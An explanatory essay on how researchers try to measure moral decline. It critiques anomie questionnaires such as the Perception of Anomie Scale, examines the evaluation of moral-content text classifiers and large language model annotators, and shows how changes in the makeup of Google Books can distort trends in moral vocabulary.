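The French sociologist Émile Durkheim brought the term "anomie" into sociology in *The Division of Labor in Society* (1893). He expected specialised work to bind people together, because a baker and a blacksmith need each other. Marks (1974) recounts in *Durkheim's Theory of Anomie* that anomie appears only at the end of Durkheim's optimistic book, as an abnormal case in which no rules govern the relations between the parts of the economy.

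In his 1897 chapter *Anomic Suicide*, Durkheim described society as a power that controls people as well as attracting them. He argued that human wants have no natural limit, and that society limits them by teaching people what someone in their position can reasonably expect. A sudden slump or boom upsets those expectations. A merchant whose income triples in a year no longer knows how much is enough, and Durkheim thought this could lead to suicide just as ruin could.

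Textbooks usually translate anomie as "normlessness". Puffer (2009), in *Durkheim Did Not Say "Normlessness"*, compared the definitions of anomic suicide in introductory textbooks from 1996 to 2007 with Durkheim's own and found only one textbook that defined it correctly. Durkheim's original concept came from an analysis of the business cycle.

The American sociologist Robert Merton changed the concept in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), arguing that a society can push some of its members to break its rules by urging everyone towards a goal such as wealth while giving many people no legitimate way to reach it. *Anomie and Strain* (2003) separates two theories that Merton tended to treat as one. In the theory of anomie, norms weaken throughout a society that stresses goals far more than the proper means of reaching them. In the theory of strain, individuals turn to illegitimate means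 because the legitimate ones are closed to them. A burglar with no prospect of a job fits the theory of strain. A banker who commits fraud despite having plenty of legitimate opportunities fits the theory of anomie, and a researcher who measured only blocked opportunities would miss this kind of case.

In 1956 another American sociologist, Leo Srole, published a short questionnaire to test whether anomie contributes to ethnic prejudice. Respondents agree or disagree with five statements: that public officials don't care about the average man, that a person has to live for today, that the average man's lot is getting worse, that it is hardly fair to bring a child into the world, and that people don't know whom they can count on. Srole called this outlook "anomia" to distinguish it from anomie, the condition of society, but later researchers often ignored the distinction.

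In the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the share of respondents who agreed with the statement about the average man's lot (labelled *anomia5*) was 54% in 1973, 67% in 1980, 47% in 1985 and 67% in 1994, the last year with data. Shared norms are unlikely to collapse and recover that quickly. The statement is about living conditions, so the answers probably followed the economy and the political mood.

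Comparisons between countries also look unreliable. In 1987, 72% of Britons but only 25% of the French agreed that a person has to live pretty much for today, according to figures from Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics. British norms may have been weaker, or "living for today" may sound sensible in one language and reckless in another.

Even the layout of the questionnaire can affect the answers. Smith (1983), in *An Experimental Comparison of Clustered and Scattered Scale Items*, tested three of Srole's statements on about 1,500 Americans. Half were given the statements one after another, and half were given them at least 26 questions apart. Grouping the statements changed how many people agreed with the one about bringing a child into the world. It also raised the association between that statement and the one about public officials from 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 is a perfect association.

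Stronger associations between items make a scale look more reliable. But when Smith compared the answers with nine characteristics known to go with anomia, such as education and health, the grouped statements did no better than the scattered ones. Smith still recommended grouping for surveys that researchers want to repeat, because a block of questions is easier to reproduce exactly than a whole questionnaire.

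In *Crime and the American Dream*, Steven Messner and Richard Rosenfeld again treated anomie as a property of a society. Their institutional anomie theory holds that anomie arises when the economy dominates the family, schools and politics. Parents then fit family life around work, and students treat education as a route to a salary. These institutions lose the ability to restrain people, and crime rises. On this account, a society could be anomic even if its members felt cheerful, and a questionnaire about despair would not detect the anomie.

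### Two faults in the older measures

Teymoori, Jetten and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Anomie*, found two faults in this tradition. First, researchers had mistaken individual distress for a state of society, inferring anomie from statements such as "I feel all alone these days" and "I have no control over my destiny". A recently widowed person in a well-ordered town might agree with both.

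Researchers still use measures of this kind. *Does anomie help to explain social participation in very old age?*, published in June 2026, measures anomie with three questions, including whether respondents are coping less and less with today's way of life. These questions suit a study of how old people experience change, but they would mislead as a measure of society because the average score could rise simply as the population aged.

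The other fault was that researchers had measured anomie by its supposed results, such as the suicide or homicide rate. If the suicide rate is the measure of anomie, the claim that anomie causes suicide cannot be proved wrong. The suicide rate would be a legitimate indicator only if someone had first used a separate measure of anomie to show how closely the two correlate.

The criticism is a little unfair to institutional anomie theory, whose followers usually try to explain homicide by the strength of institutions such as the welfare state. But they tend not to measure the anomie that is supposed to connect the two.

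### Inside the Perception of Anomie Scale

Teymoori and colleagues propose measuring anomie solely as people's perception of their society. Their Perception of Anomie Scale has 12 statements, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six concern a breakdown of leadership, with three on ineffective government and three on illegitimate government. The other six concern a breakdown of the social fabric, with three on lack of trust and three on moral decline. Only the last three are about morals: that people think there are no clear moral standards, that most think it doesn't matter whether something is right if it works, and that most think dishonesty is sometimes a better way to get ahead.

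The researchers began with 32 statements, half of them adapted from older scales, and gave them to 199 first-year psychology students in Australia. The students' average age was under 20, and three quarters were women. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people answer similarly, and dropped two statements that fitted no group, 15 that fitted more than one, and finally the three weakest. One of the 12 remaining statements, "Some laws are not fair", had a loading of 0.41. In a sample of 199, a correlation of that size has a margin of error of about 0.12, so a different class of students could easily have produced a different scale.

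The next study tested the 12 statements on 214 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A model with two dimensions fitted well (comparative fit index 0.96), and a model with one fitted badly (0.74). Internal consistency was 0.69 for social fabric and 0.74 for leadership among the Australian students, and 0.81 and 0.87 among the Americans.

It isn't entirely clear what respondents were judging. Teymoori and colleagues write that participants rated how much most others in their society would agree with each statement. But under the instruction printed with the items, respondents rate how much they themselves agree. Someone who trusts the government but thinks few others do might rate "The government is legitimate" at 6 under the printed instruction and at 2 under the one described in the text.

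The total score also fits the theory poorly. It is the average of the two dimensions:

A = (F + L) / 2

where F is the average for social fabric and L the average for leadership. Teymoori and colleagues argue that anomie emerges only when both break down together. Yet a country with F = 2 and L = 7, where people trust each other and despise their rulers, gets the same 4.5 as a country with 4.5 on both. Anyone interested in morals should use the social fabric score and leave the total alone.

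One strength of the scale is that its scores were almost unrelated to political views in two samples. The total score had a correlation of 0.09 with party preference among 285 Americans, and *Perceptions of anomie in society shape support for wealth redistribution* (Kirkland, Klebl and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.01 with political orientation among 573 others. Answers to Gallup's question on moral values, by contrast, differ greatly by party. However, correlations close to zero at two dates don't rule out swings in the scale's scores when the government changes.

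The influence of individual temperament is harder to remove. The social fabric score correlated 0.41 with a test of personal pessimism, which has items such as "If something can go wrong for me, it will", so the two measures share about 17% of their variance. Pessimists may live in worse neighbourhoods, but the score probably still partly measures people's pessimism rather than the state of their society, as older scales did.

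### Students in 28 countries

Between January 2014 and February 2015, the team gave the scale to 6,112 students in 28 countries. The samples ranged from 74 people in Britain to 557 in Indonesia, and they also differed in sex ratio and age. All 150 Pakistani participants were men, for example, and the Spanish students were on average 17 years older than the Japanese.

| Country | Social fabric | Leadership | Total | Reliability of total | Correlation between dimensions |
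| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pakistan | 5.03 | 5.28 | 5.15 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Spain | 4.04 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Iran | 4.77 | 4.51 | 4.64 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| China | 4.21 | 4.06 | 4.14 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Singapore | 4.16 | 3.44 | 3.80 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Denmark | 3.48 | 3.69 | 3.59 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

Higher scores mean more perceived breakdown. Spain's total is almost a point above Singapore's, although Spanish students rated their social fabric slightly better. Students in Iran rated their leadership more favourably than students in Spain did. Some Iranian students may have been cautious about calling their government illegitimate, even in an anonymous survey.

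National averages correlated −0.76 with an index of transparency, −0.75 with GDP per head, 0.56 with inequality and 0.51 with unemployment. Teymoori and colleagues regard these results as strong support for the scale's validity, and they do show that students' impressions track real differences between their countries. But the transparency index draws on expert assessments and opinion surveys, so part of that correlation is between two sets of perceptions. The dispute over emancipative values also showed that people's habits in answering surveys can vary with national wealth.

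The link with wealth isn't quite what Durkheim's theory predicts either. Durkheim blamed anomie on sudden change and thought poverty restrained people's wants. The researchers explain high scores in Brazil and India by rapid growth, in Portugal by economic crisis and in Pakistan by internal conflict, but explanations chosen after the results are known can fit almost any ranking. China, which they name early in the paper as a country where rapid growth has created instability, scored below the international average of 4.33.

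### Invariance and the direction of the wording

Researchers can compare these averages only if the statements work the same way in every country, a property called scalar invariance. Teymoori and colleagues report no test of it. Their figures give reason for doubt, because the two dimensions correlate 0.55 in Denmark and only 0.12 in Portugal, and reliability falls to 0.59 in Pakistan. Researchers have run such tests on other scales. *Revisiting the Middleton Alienation Scale* (Lytkina, 2020) tests an older scale, and *Test of Invariance of the Anomie Brief Scale with the Alignment Method* tests a scale about the new social rules of the COVID-19 pandemic, with 4,911 people in 12 Latin American countries. Neither result would carry over to a different set of statements.

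The closest check on the Perception of Anomie Scale itself comes from Chile, where Cea-Leiva, Salvo-Garrido and Dominguez-Lara (2024) gave it to 383 students in Temuco for *Adaptation and Validation of the Perception of Anomie Scale*. The original two-dimensional model fitted poorly (CFI 0.84), and they reached a good fit (CFI 0.98) only after they switched to a more flexible model and dropped five of the 12 statements. They tested invariance only between men and women, and the shortened scale worked equivalently for both. Reliability for the social fabric dimension was only 0.57, and they advise against using the scale for practical decisions about individuals.

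The two "dimensions" may partly reflect how people respond to negative and positive wording. In the full scale, five of the six social fabric statements are negative, meaning that agreement signals breakdown. The exception is "People are cooperative". Only two of the six leadership statements are negative, and the rest are favourable, such as "The government is legitimate". The five statements that the Chilean team dropped included all three that were worded differently from the majority in their group. As a result, every social fabric statement in the shortened version is negative and every leadership statement is positive.

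The wording could also distort comparisons between countries. Suppose people in one country tend to agree with any statement, whatever their society is like, and this adds half a point to every answer. Their social fabric score rises by 0.33, because agreeing with five of the statements raises it and agreeing with one lowers it. Their leadership score falls by 0.17.

### Reliability within and between 44 countries

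The largest cross-national use so far is in *Country-level instability is related to a stronger perceived climate of polarization* (Lee, Kirkland and Bastian, 2026). In May and June 2024, a survey company put the 12 statements to 8,917 adults in 44 countries, about 200 in each. The participants came from the company's existing panels and weren't representative of their countries. They perceived more breakdown of the social fabric in countries with higher unemployment, inequality and homicide and with less effective government, much as in the student study.

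Lee and colleagues report two reliabilities for the social fabric score, 0.71 within countries and 0.92 between them. The first measures how consistently the six statements distinguish people in the same country, and the second measures how consistently they distinguish country averages. With a reliability of 0.71, an individual's score is uncertain by roughly 0.9 points in either direction, which is a lot on a seven-point scale. The between-country reliability is higher largely because individual quirks cancel out when researchers average the scores of 200 people.

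So the scale can rank countries fairly consistently even though it measures individuals roughly. But this consistency is not evidence that the statements measure anomie, because anything that shifts a whole country's answers in the same direction, such as a gloomy press or a habit of agreeing, raises the between-country reliability just as real anomie would. The hypothetical habit of agreeing described above would shift a country's social fabric score by 0.33, slightly more than the standard deviation of about 0.30 between countries. The article mentions measurement invariance for its polarization scale but not for the anomie scale. The reliability of 0.92 also applies to differences between countries in one year, not to changes over time.

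Only 10.6% of the variation in social fabric scores lies between countries. Removing random error, by multiplying each part of the variance by its reliability, raises the share to about 13%. People in the same country therefore disagree about the state of their society far more than countries differ on average. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, since they live in different neighbourhoods. But it is hard to reconcile with the theory, which defines anomie as a perception that members of a society share.

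### Perceived and actual breakdown

The scale's creators claim to measure perceived conditions, not objective ones. Teymoori and colleagues write that events such as war or economic crisis may trigger these perceptions. Kirkland and colleagues, whose team includes one of the scale's creators, give the example of a community where crime is stable but media coverage of isolated incidents convinces people that public safety is deteriorating. By their definition, anomie would rise there.

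Measuring perceptions is defensible because they have consequences of their own. In the student study, people who saw more anomie were less satisfied with their lives (a correlation of −0.28) and identified less with their country (−0.29). In Kirkland and colleagues' American sample, people who saw more anomie were more likely to want drastic change (0.42). A government trying to anticipate unrest might reasonably care more about these perceptions than about how many people return lost wallets.

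Because of this definition, the scale cannot by itself establish that norms have weakened. It would give the same reading in the community with stable crime as in one where crime had really risen. The correlations with national indicators show that perceptions and conditions often vary together across countries, but those indicators mostly concern wealth and government, not honesty.

"Breakdown" also implies that something used to be intact, which a single survey can't show. A country where strangers have never trusted each other would score high even if nothing had broken down. But unlike questions about moral decline, the scale's statements describe society "today", so researchers could repeat them and compare the answers instead of relying on people's memories of the past.

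Chile is an example of how weak such a comparison can be. Its students averaged 4.53 in the 28-country study and 4.6 in the later one, and Cea-Leiva and colleagues conclude that perceived anomie has increased. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8, the margin of error for the difference between samples of 151 and 383 is about 0.15, twice the reported rise. Both were also convenience samples, the later one from a single city. Between the two surveys, Chile went through mass protests in 2019 and rejected a proposed constitution, so either the upheaval barely affected these perceptions or the samples were too different to show its effect.

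Researchers could begin testing now whether answers to the scale reflect conduct. Many of the countries in the lost-wallet experiment are also among the 44 that Lee and colleagues studied. If the social fabric score tracks honesty, people should return wallets less often in countries where respondents say their compatriots think dishonesty helps people get ahead.

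## How classifiers detect moral content in text

Unlike anomie scales, text classifiers need no respondents. Most of them look for the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory. The oldest classifiers count words, later ones learn from examples labelled by people, and the newest follow written instructions.

### One sentence, three methods

In the invented post "Caring for the homeless only rewards laziness, says the mayor," the mayor dismisses an appeal to care and argues from fairness that people should get only what they have earned. The person who wrote the post gives no opinion.

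A moral dictionary is a list of words sorted by moral concern, such as care or fairness. For each concern, a program counts the matching words in a text and divides by the text's total number of words. For example, a ten-word post might use the word "caring" to describe a mayor dismissing care in an argument based on fairness. If the dictionary lists "caring" under care and contains none of the post's other words, the post scores 1/10 for care and 0 for fairness. Anyone can check this calculation by hand, but it counts the concern the mayor dismisses and misses the fairness concern behind the argument.

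Fine-tuning starts from a language model, such as BERT, that developers have already trained on a large amount of general text. The model turns the post into a list of numbers, h, which depends on the words and their context (768 numbers in the standard version of BERT). A final layer converts them into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w is a set of weights, one for each number, and b is a constant. During training, software adjusts w, b and the model itself so that p comes out close to 1 for posts that people labelled "fairness" and close to 0 for the rest. For the mayor's post, p might be 0.7. The researcher chooses a cut-off, often 0.5, above which a post counts as a case of fairness. A lower cut-off catches more real cases and produces more false alarms. A fine-tuned model can detect an argument about undeserved rewards even if the word "fair" is missing, provided the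 training data contained similar posts.

Prompting needs no labelled examples. The researcher asks a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT to mark each of the five concerns as true or false for a given post. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared asking about one concern at a time with asking about all five in a single request. It measured the results by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses real cases or raises false alarms. With GPT-4o-mini on Reddit comments, the single request raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for purity. Asking about one concern while supplying the model's answers on the other four worked about as well, so those answers probably provide useful context. Adding definitions, examples or step-by-step reasoning did not significantly improve the results further.

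### Where the labels come from

Fine-tuned models learn from human labels, and researchers score all three kinds of classifier against them. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, describe three widely used English-language collections:

| | Twitter | Reddit | News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texts | 33,686 | 17,885 | 54,867 |
| Annotators | 23, trained | 6, trained | 654 crowd workers |
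| Average annotators per text | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Agreement on care | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on purity | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

The agreement score is twice the share of cases in which two annotators agree, minus 1. The score of 0.71 for tweets means annotators agree on about 86% of them, and the score of 0.33 for news passages means they agree on about 67%. Tossing coins would give 50%. At least two thirds of the news passages had only one annotator, so agreement on those passages is unknown.

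The 0.83 for purity on Reddit is weak evidence that annotators shared an idea of purity, because they can score highly on a rare category mostly by agreeing that it is absent. If two annotators each marked a random 5% of comments as purity, they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, of all comments, and their score would be 0.81. Using a measure that corrects for this effect, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, found low to moderate agreement in the Twitter collection, with noticeably lower agreement on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness.

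Before scoring a classifier, researchers usually turn conflicting labels into one answer. Suppose one of three annotators marks the mayor's post as fairness. A majority vote would label fairness absent, while an inclusive rule would label it present because at least one annotator marked it. A Bayesian model instead estimates the probability that fairness is present, based on how common the concern is and how reliable each annotator seems to be.

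Suppose 20% of posts are about fairness, and each annotator catches half of those posts and wrongly marks 10% of the others. If one annotator marks a post as being about fairness and two don't, the weight is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 for fairness being present and 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.065 for it being absent. The probability that the post is about fairness is therefore 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.065), or about 28%.

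The choice of rule also affects how common a moral concern appears. In the Twitter collection, purity accounts for 9.3% of the individual judgements that Ren and colleagues count. But at least one annotator marked purity in about 22% of the tweets, judging by the figures for each topic in Skórski's *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026).

Majority voting can make the task look easier than it is, especially if researchers also remove the disputed cases. In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) treated the majority label as correct for Reddit comments. They dropped comments that some annotators had called moral and others non-moral, comments with a single annotator, and all comments on French politics, where agreement was low. These exclusions and a filter for uncertain annotators left 5,594 of the 17,886 comments. GPT-4 did best among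 the models they tested, but a system that monitored a whole platform would have to label the disputed comments too. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares newer models with people on ethical judgements, uses the majority label only as a "pragmatic comparison point".

### Scores for rare categories

In an invented test, 50 of 1,000 posts are about purity, and a classifier gives these results:

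| | Flagged as purity | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About purity (50) | 20 | 30 |
| Not about purity (950) | 30 | 920 |

The classifier is right about 940 posts, so its accuracy is 94%. Yet it found only 20 of the 50 purity posts, a sensitivity of 40%, and only 20 of its 50 flags were correct, a precision of 40%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

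This formula gives an F1 of 0.40 for purity and 0.97 for posts that are not about purity. Some researchers report a weighted F1, which averages the two in proportion to the number of posts in each group: 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.94. A program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate, better than the classifier, but its F1 for purity would be 0. The F1 for purity is therefore a better measure of whether a classifier can detect purity than accuracy or the weighted F1.

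The gap is just as wide in real tests. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the Twitter collection, F1 for "absent" was between 0.91 and 0.96 for all five concerns, but F1 for the moral labels, such as "care" or "harm", was between 0.34 and 0.59.

Another common score, AUC, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random post with the moral concern above a random post without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC can also make a classifier look better than it is. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) checked their classifier against human labels for 100 tweets about COVID-19. Its AUC was 0.84, but its average precision, which summarises precision across all cut-offs, was only 0.56. They advise caution about its estimates for rare concerns.

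### Two verdicts on the same model

In July 2025, a month before the Bayesian evaluation, the same two researchers had published a much less favourable one. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, compared prompted models with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that they fine-tuned themselves. They used the inclusive rule. These are the F1 scores on Twitter:

| Concern | DeBERTa trained on Twitter | DeBERTa trained on Reddit | Claude Sonnet 4, prompted |
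| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fairness | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Loyalty | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Authority | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Purity | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

On Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5% of the comments labelled as purity, and GPT-4o-mini missed 90%. F1 is safer than miss rate for comparing these models with DeBERTa. The paper lists DeBERTa's miss rate for purity on Reddit as 13% but its sensitivity as 57%, which would mean a miss rate of 43%, so the two figures must come from different cut-offs.

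A more elaborate prompt hardly changed Sonnet 4's F1 for purity on Reddit, but the error rates in the July paper imply that it raised the share of the same comments flagged as having any moral content from about 63% to about 80%. A researcher who switched prompts halfway through a series would therefore record an increase in moral language even if the comments themselves had not changed.

In the August evaluation, Skorski and Landowska reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on all three collections and estimated the correct labels with a Bayesian model of the annotators. On average, the language models missed 19.4% of real cases, compared with 52.7% for the human annotators. The models wrongly flagged 16.1% of the other texts, compared with 10.1% for the humans. Overall, the models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators.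 Sonnet 4's miss rate for purity on Reddit was now 7.9%.

Different ways of handling disagreement among annotators could explain much of this. In a hypothetical set of 100 comments that at least one annotator marked as purity, 30 are clear cases and 70 were marked by only one annotator. A model flags 27 of the clear cases and 4 of the others. It has missed 69% of the purity comments if one annotator's mark is enough to count, but only 10% if just the clear cases count.

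The two papers also used different prompts and compared the models with different alternatives, and both differences matter. A language model can outperform the average annotator but still do worse than a classifier trained on thousands of examples labeled under the inclusive rule.

The August method also treats the language model as an annotator, so the model's answers help determine the truth it is scored against. In the example of the mayor's post, fairness had a 28% probability of being present. If a language model that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly marks 15% of other posts also marks fairness here, the probability rises to 67%, which makes the model's answer more likely right than wrong. An independent expert reviewed posts where the models had found much more moral content than the annotators and mostly sided with the models, but this was one person's view of a selected set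 of posts. Scoring one set of stored answers under all three rules would show how much of the conflict comes from the choice of rule.

### Predicting individual annotators

Ren and colleagues avoid choosing a single truth by training a classifier to predict how a particular annotator would label a tweet. In the simpler version, the classifier computes scores from the text and then adds a correction for the annotator:

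score for annotator j = score from the text + bias of annotator j

Each of the 23 annotators has three biases, one each for the positive side of a concern, the negative side and "absent". In a simplified version with only "present" and "absent", if a tweet's text alone gives a 50% chance of "present", a bias of +1 raises that chance to 73% and a bias of −1 lowers it to 27%.

Macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores over the labels, rose from 0.63 to 0.67 with these corrections. A more flexible version that learns separate weights for each annotator reached 0.73. Scores for authority and purity rose most. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be systematic, in that some annotators reliably find more purity in tweets than others do, and software can learn which annotators do so.

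Anyone measuring a whole population therefore has to decide whose reading to use. The flexible version's predictions, averaged across all 23 annotators, matched the combined labels less well than ordinary BERT's did, partly because some groups of annotators had never labelled the same tweets. The 23 trained annotators also weren't a sample of the public. The makers of a national index could recruit annotators who resemble the population and report how far their readings differ, but the index would then be partly a survey.

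### New topics, platforms and languages

DeBERTa's scores on Twitter fell by 0.08 to 0.16 when it was trained on Reddit data instead, but it still beat the prompted model on every moral concern except fairness. The Reddit labels followed the same inclusive rule, which may have helped.

Prompting does better than fine-tuned classifiers when the texts are less like the classifiers' training data. Chen and colleagues compared their all-at-once prompt with Mformer, a set of fine-tuned classifiers. Mformer did better on the Twitter, Reddit and news collections it was trained on. The prompt had a significantly higher AUC on three of four datasets that Mformer wasn't trained on, which included short rules of everyday conduct and scenarios written for psychology experiments. Even when GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned on 30,000 examples, the untuned prompt was still the best method in 12 of 20 comparisons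 on those four datasets.

The most recent comparison, by Fu and Rizoiu in September 2026, also has no overall winner. Their classifier is a fine-tuned Llama model with extra training on hate speech and on the words that annotators gave as their reasons.

| F1 | Fu and Rizoiu's classifier | Mformer | Chen and colleagues' prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Debate arguments | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
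| Psychology scenarios | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

The prompted systems in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may well understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. A stronger model would still be scored against labels on which people disagree.

Annotators' labels and classifiers' accuracy vary by topic, even within one platform. At least one annotator marked purity in 53% of tweets about #MeToo but in only 9% of tweets about the Baltimore protests, according to Skórski. A classifier can therefore do well on mixed data partly by recognising the topic. Skórski's simple classifier had an AUC of 0.85 for care across all Reddit comments and 0.77 among comments on US politics. Among tweets from a hate-speech dataset, its AUC for care was 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

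Skórski mainly wanted to test whether moral content survives translation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated about 50,000 posts from English into Polish, and Skórski trained the same kind of classifier on each version. AUC was typically only 0.01 to 0.02 lower in Polish. The Polish posts kept the labels from the English originals, so the result shows that translation preserves the cues that English-speaking annotators noticed. It doesn't show that Polish annotators would notice the same cues, or that Poles moralise in the same way in their own writing. The comments from Brazil are a harder test because people originally wrote them in Portuguese, and no system in the table above scored more than 0.38 on them.

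### Mentioning harm and approving of it

Some labels for moral content can't show what an author approves of. A post that condemns a beating, a police report about one and a post that celebrates one all mention harm. Chen and colleagues deliberately score only whether a moral concern is relevant to a text. Skórski and Landowska merge the positive and negative sides of each concern, so "care" covers both kindness and cruelty.

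A claim about moral decline must distinguish mentions of harm from approval of it, because mentions can rise while approval falls. For example, 100 posts might mention assault in one year, of which 80 condemn it, 15 report it neutrally and 5 approve. The next year, 200 posts might mention it, of which 180 condemn it, 17 report it neutrally and 3 approve.

Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, studied a narrower kind of moral language in German texts. They define moralising as using a moral value to support a demand, such as calling for an end to meat-eating because animals suffer. A neutral description of research on child poverty contains moral vocabulary but doesn't count as moralising. They retrieved passages containing at least one word from a dictionary of about 3,000 entries, and people then checked each passage. Most of the passages did not contain moralising.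 The share that did was 18% in the training data and 45% in the test data, where experts rechecked passages first classed as neutral, so 18% is probably too low.

Becker and colleagues also gave the same instructions to students, experts and five language models, including GPT-5-mini, for 150 of the test passages. The students classed 23% to 24% of the passages as moralising, the experts 38% and the models 59%. Many of the models' false alarms came from words such as "duty" or "right" in neutral descriptions or quotations. Others came from passages that were borderline or lacked context. If newspapers began to quote moralising politicians more often, such a model could wrongly record a rise in moralising by the newspapers themselves.

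*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes the same confusion in content moderation. People who oppose hate speech often quote it, and moderation software then classifies their replies as hateful. Teaching the software to distinguish using hateful language from quoting it reduces these errors.

Detecting approval is a separate task with its own error rate. In one test by Chen and colleagues, models had to decide whether a short social scenario supported a value, opposed it or was unrelated to it. The best model was right 64% of the time. For the invented post about the homeless, a program would also have to work out that the opinion is the mayor's and that the author hasn't given one.

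### Scale, repeatability and access to the past

Despite these faults, classifiers can process large amounts of text. Skórski's translation of 50,000 posts cost about $200, and Skorski and Landowska sent more than a million queries to language models. At that scale, researchers can compare moral language in many towns from week to week, which surveys can't do. But a classifier that labels quotations as the author's own views will repeat that error however many posts it processes.

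Classifiers also give repeatable results. A fine-tuned model will give the same post the same label in ten years if its files are unchanged, whereas human annotators may become stricter or more lenient. Researchers who find a fault in a classifier can correct it and relabel the entire archive, but they cannot redo a survey from 1970. Researchers have less control over prompted models that run on a company's servers. In one of Skorski and Landowska's additional experiments, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected about 10% of the Twitter data as abusive or sexual, and the rejected posts were probably not a random sample of moral language.

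The strongest argument for classifiers is that they can be applied to newspapers, parliamentary debates, letters and song lyrics from periods without surveys. But the three labelled collections date from 2016 to 2022, so a text from 1900 differs even more from the training data than an Instagram comment does. Researchers would need to label a sample of passages from each decade by hand to find out how well a classifier works on them. If 5% of passages concern purity, a random sample of 400 contains only about 20 of them, and the estimated share of purity passages that the classifier detects has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take nearly 7,700 passages per decade.

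## Whose words end up in the data

Even a classifier that labelled every passage correctly could show a moral change that never happened, because a collection of texts, called a corpus, can change while the people who write them stay the same. Researchers studying the history of moral language have mostly used Google Books, which gives the yearly frequency of words and short phrases in millions of digitised books.

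### Moral words in a century of books

*The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined* (Kesebir and Kesebir, 2012) tracked 50 virtue words, such as "honesty", "patience" and "compassion", in twentieth-century American books. Use of 74% of them fell significantly. General moral terms such as "decency" and "conscience" also declined, and the researchers concluded that moral ideals had largely faded from public conversation.

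Michael Prinzing, who works for a university programme that promotes character education, later tracked the use of the same 50 words from 1800 to 2022. It fell steeply in the nineteenth century, levelled off around 1920 and has risen since the 1990s. Prinzing found no significant change between 1900 and 1999, the period in which the Kesebirs had found a decline.

Much of the disagreement may come from how the researchers combined the words. The Kesebirs tested each word separately and counted how many fell, while Prinzing estimated the average change in frequency, which depends mainly on the most common words. Suppose nine rare words each fall from 10 uses per million words to 5, while one common word, "love", rises from 300 to 345. Nine of the ten words have declined, but total use of the ten is unchanged.

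In a broader 2019 study, *Twentieth century morality*, Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam found a more mixed pattern. They tracked the use of 304 words and word stems, taken from a dictionary based on Moral Foundations Theory, from 1900 to 2007. They expressed each word's use in a given year as a percentage of its peak, then averaged the words in each group. General moral words ("good", "evil", "wrong") and purity words fell until about 1980 and then rebounded sharply. Loyalty words rose throughout the century, and harm words rose steeply from about 1980.

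The use of authority words in books peaked in the late 1960s, mainly because of stems such as "rebel" and "disobe-". The peak therefore reflects more writing about defying authority, not necessarily more support for authority. The fairness words didn't form a usable group, because when the researchers split them at random into two halves, the trends of the halves had a correlation of −0.82.

In an article for a general audience, Haslam, McGrath and Wheeler (2019) wrote that values such as care and compassion are "more important to us now than they were in the 1980s". That claim goes well beyond their evidence, which was counts of words in books. Widening concepts of harm or a change in which books Google holds could produce the same rise. In their academic paper, they are more careful and warn that the corpus reflects what publishers print, which may not be what the public likes. Prinzing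 also says that we can't learn much about whether people are honest from the use of words like "honesty".

### A library that changes its stock

Google Books holds, in principle, one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a little-read monograph. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, also found that scientific texts made up a growing share of the corpus during the twentieth century. One sign is that "Figure" with a capital F, as used in captions, became more common than "figure" in the 1960s. Of the English collections they examined, only the second version of the fiction collection was not heavily influenced by professional texts.

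A word's overall frequency is an average over kinds of book:

F = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …

where s is each kind's share of the corpus and r is how often the word appears in that kind. F can change because writers change their habits (r) or because the mix changes (s). According to Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues (2021), in *The rise and fall of rationality in language*, fiction made up about 5% of the English data until 1975 and about 35% in recent years. Suppose a moral word appears 100 times per million words in fiction and 20 times in everything else. Its overall frequency then doubles, from 24 to 48, without any novelist or scientist using it more.

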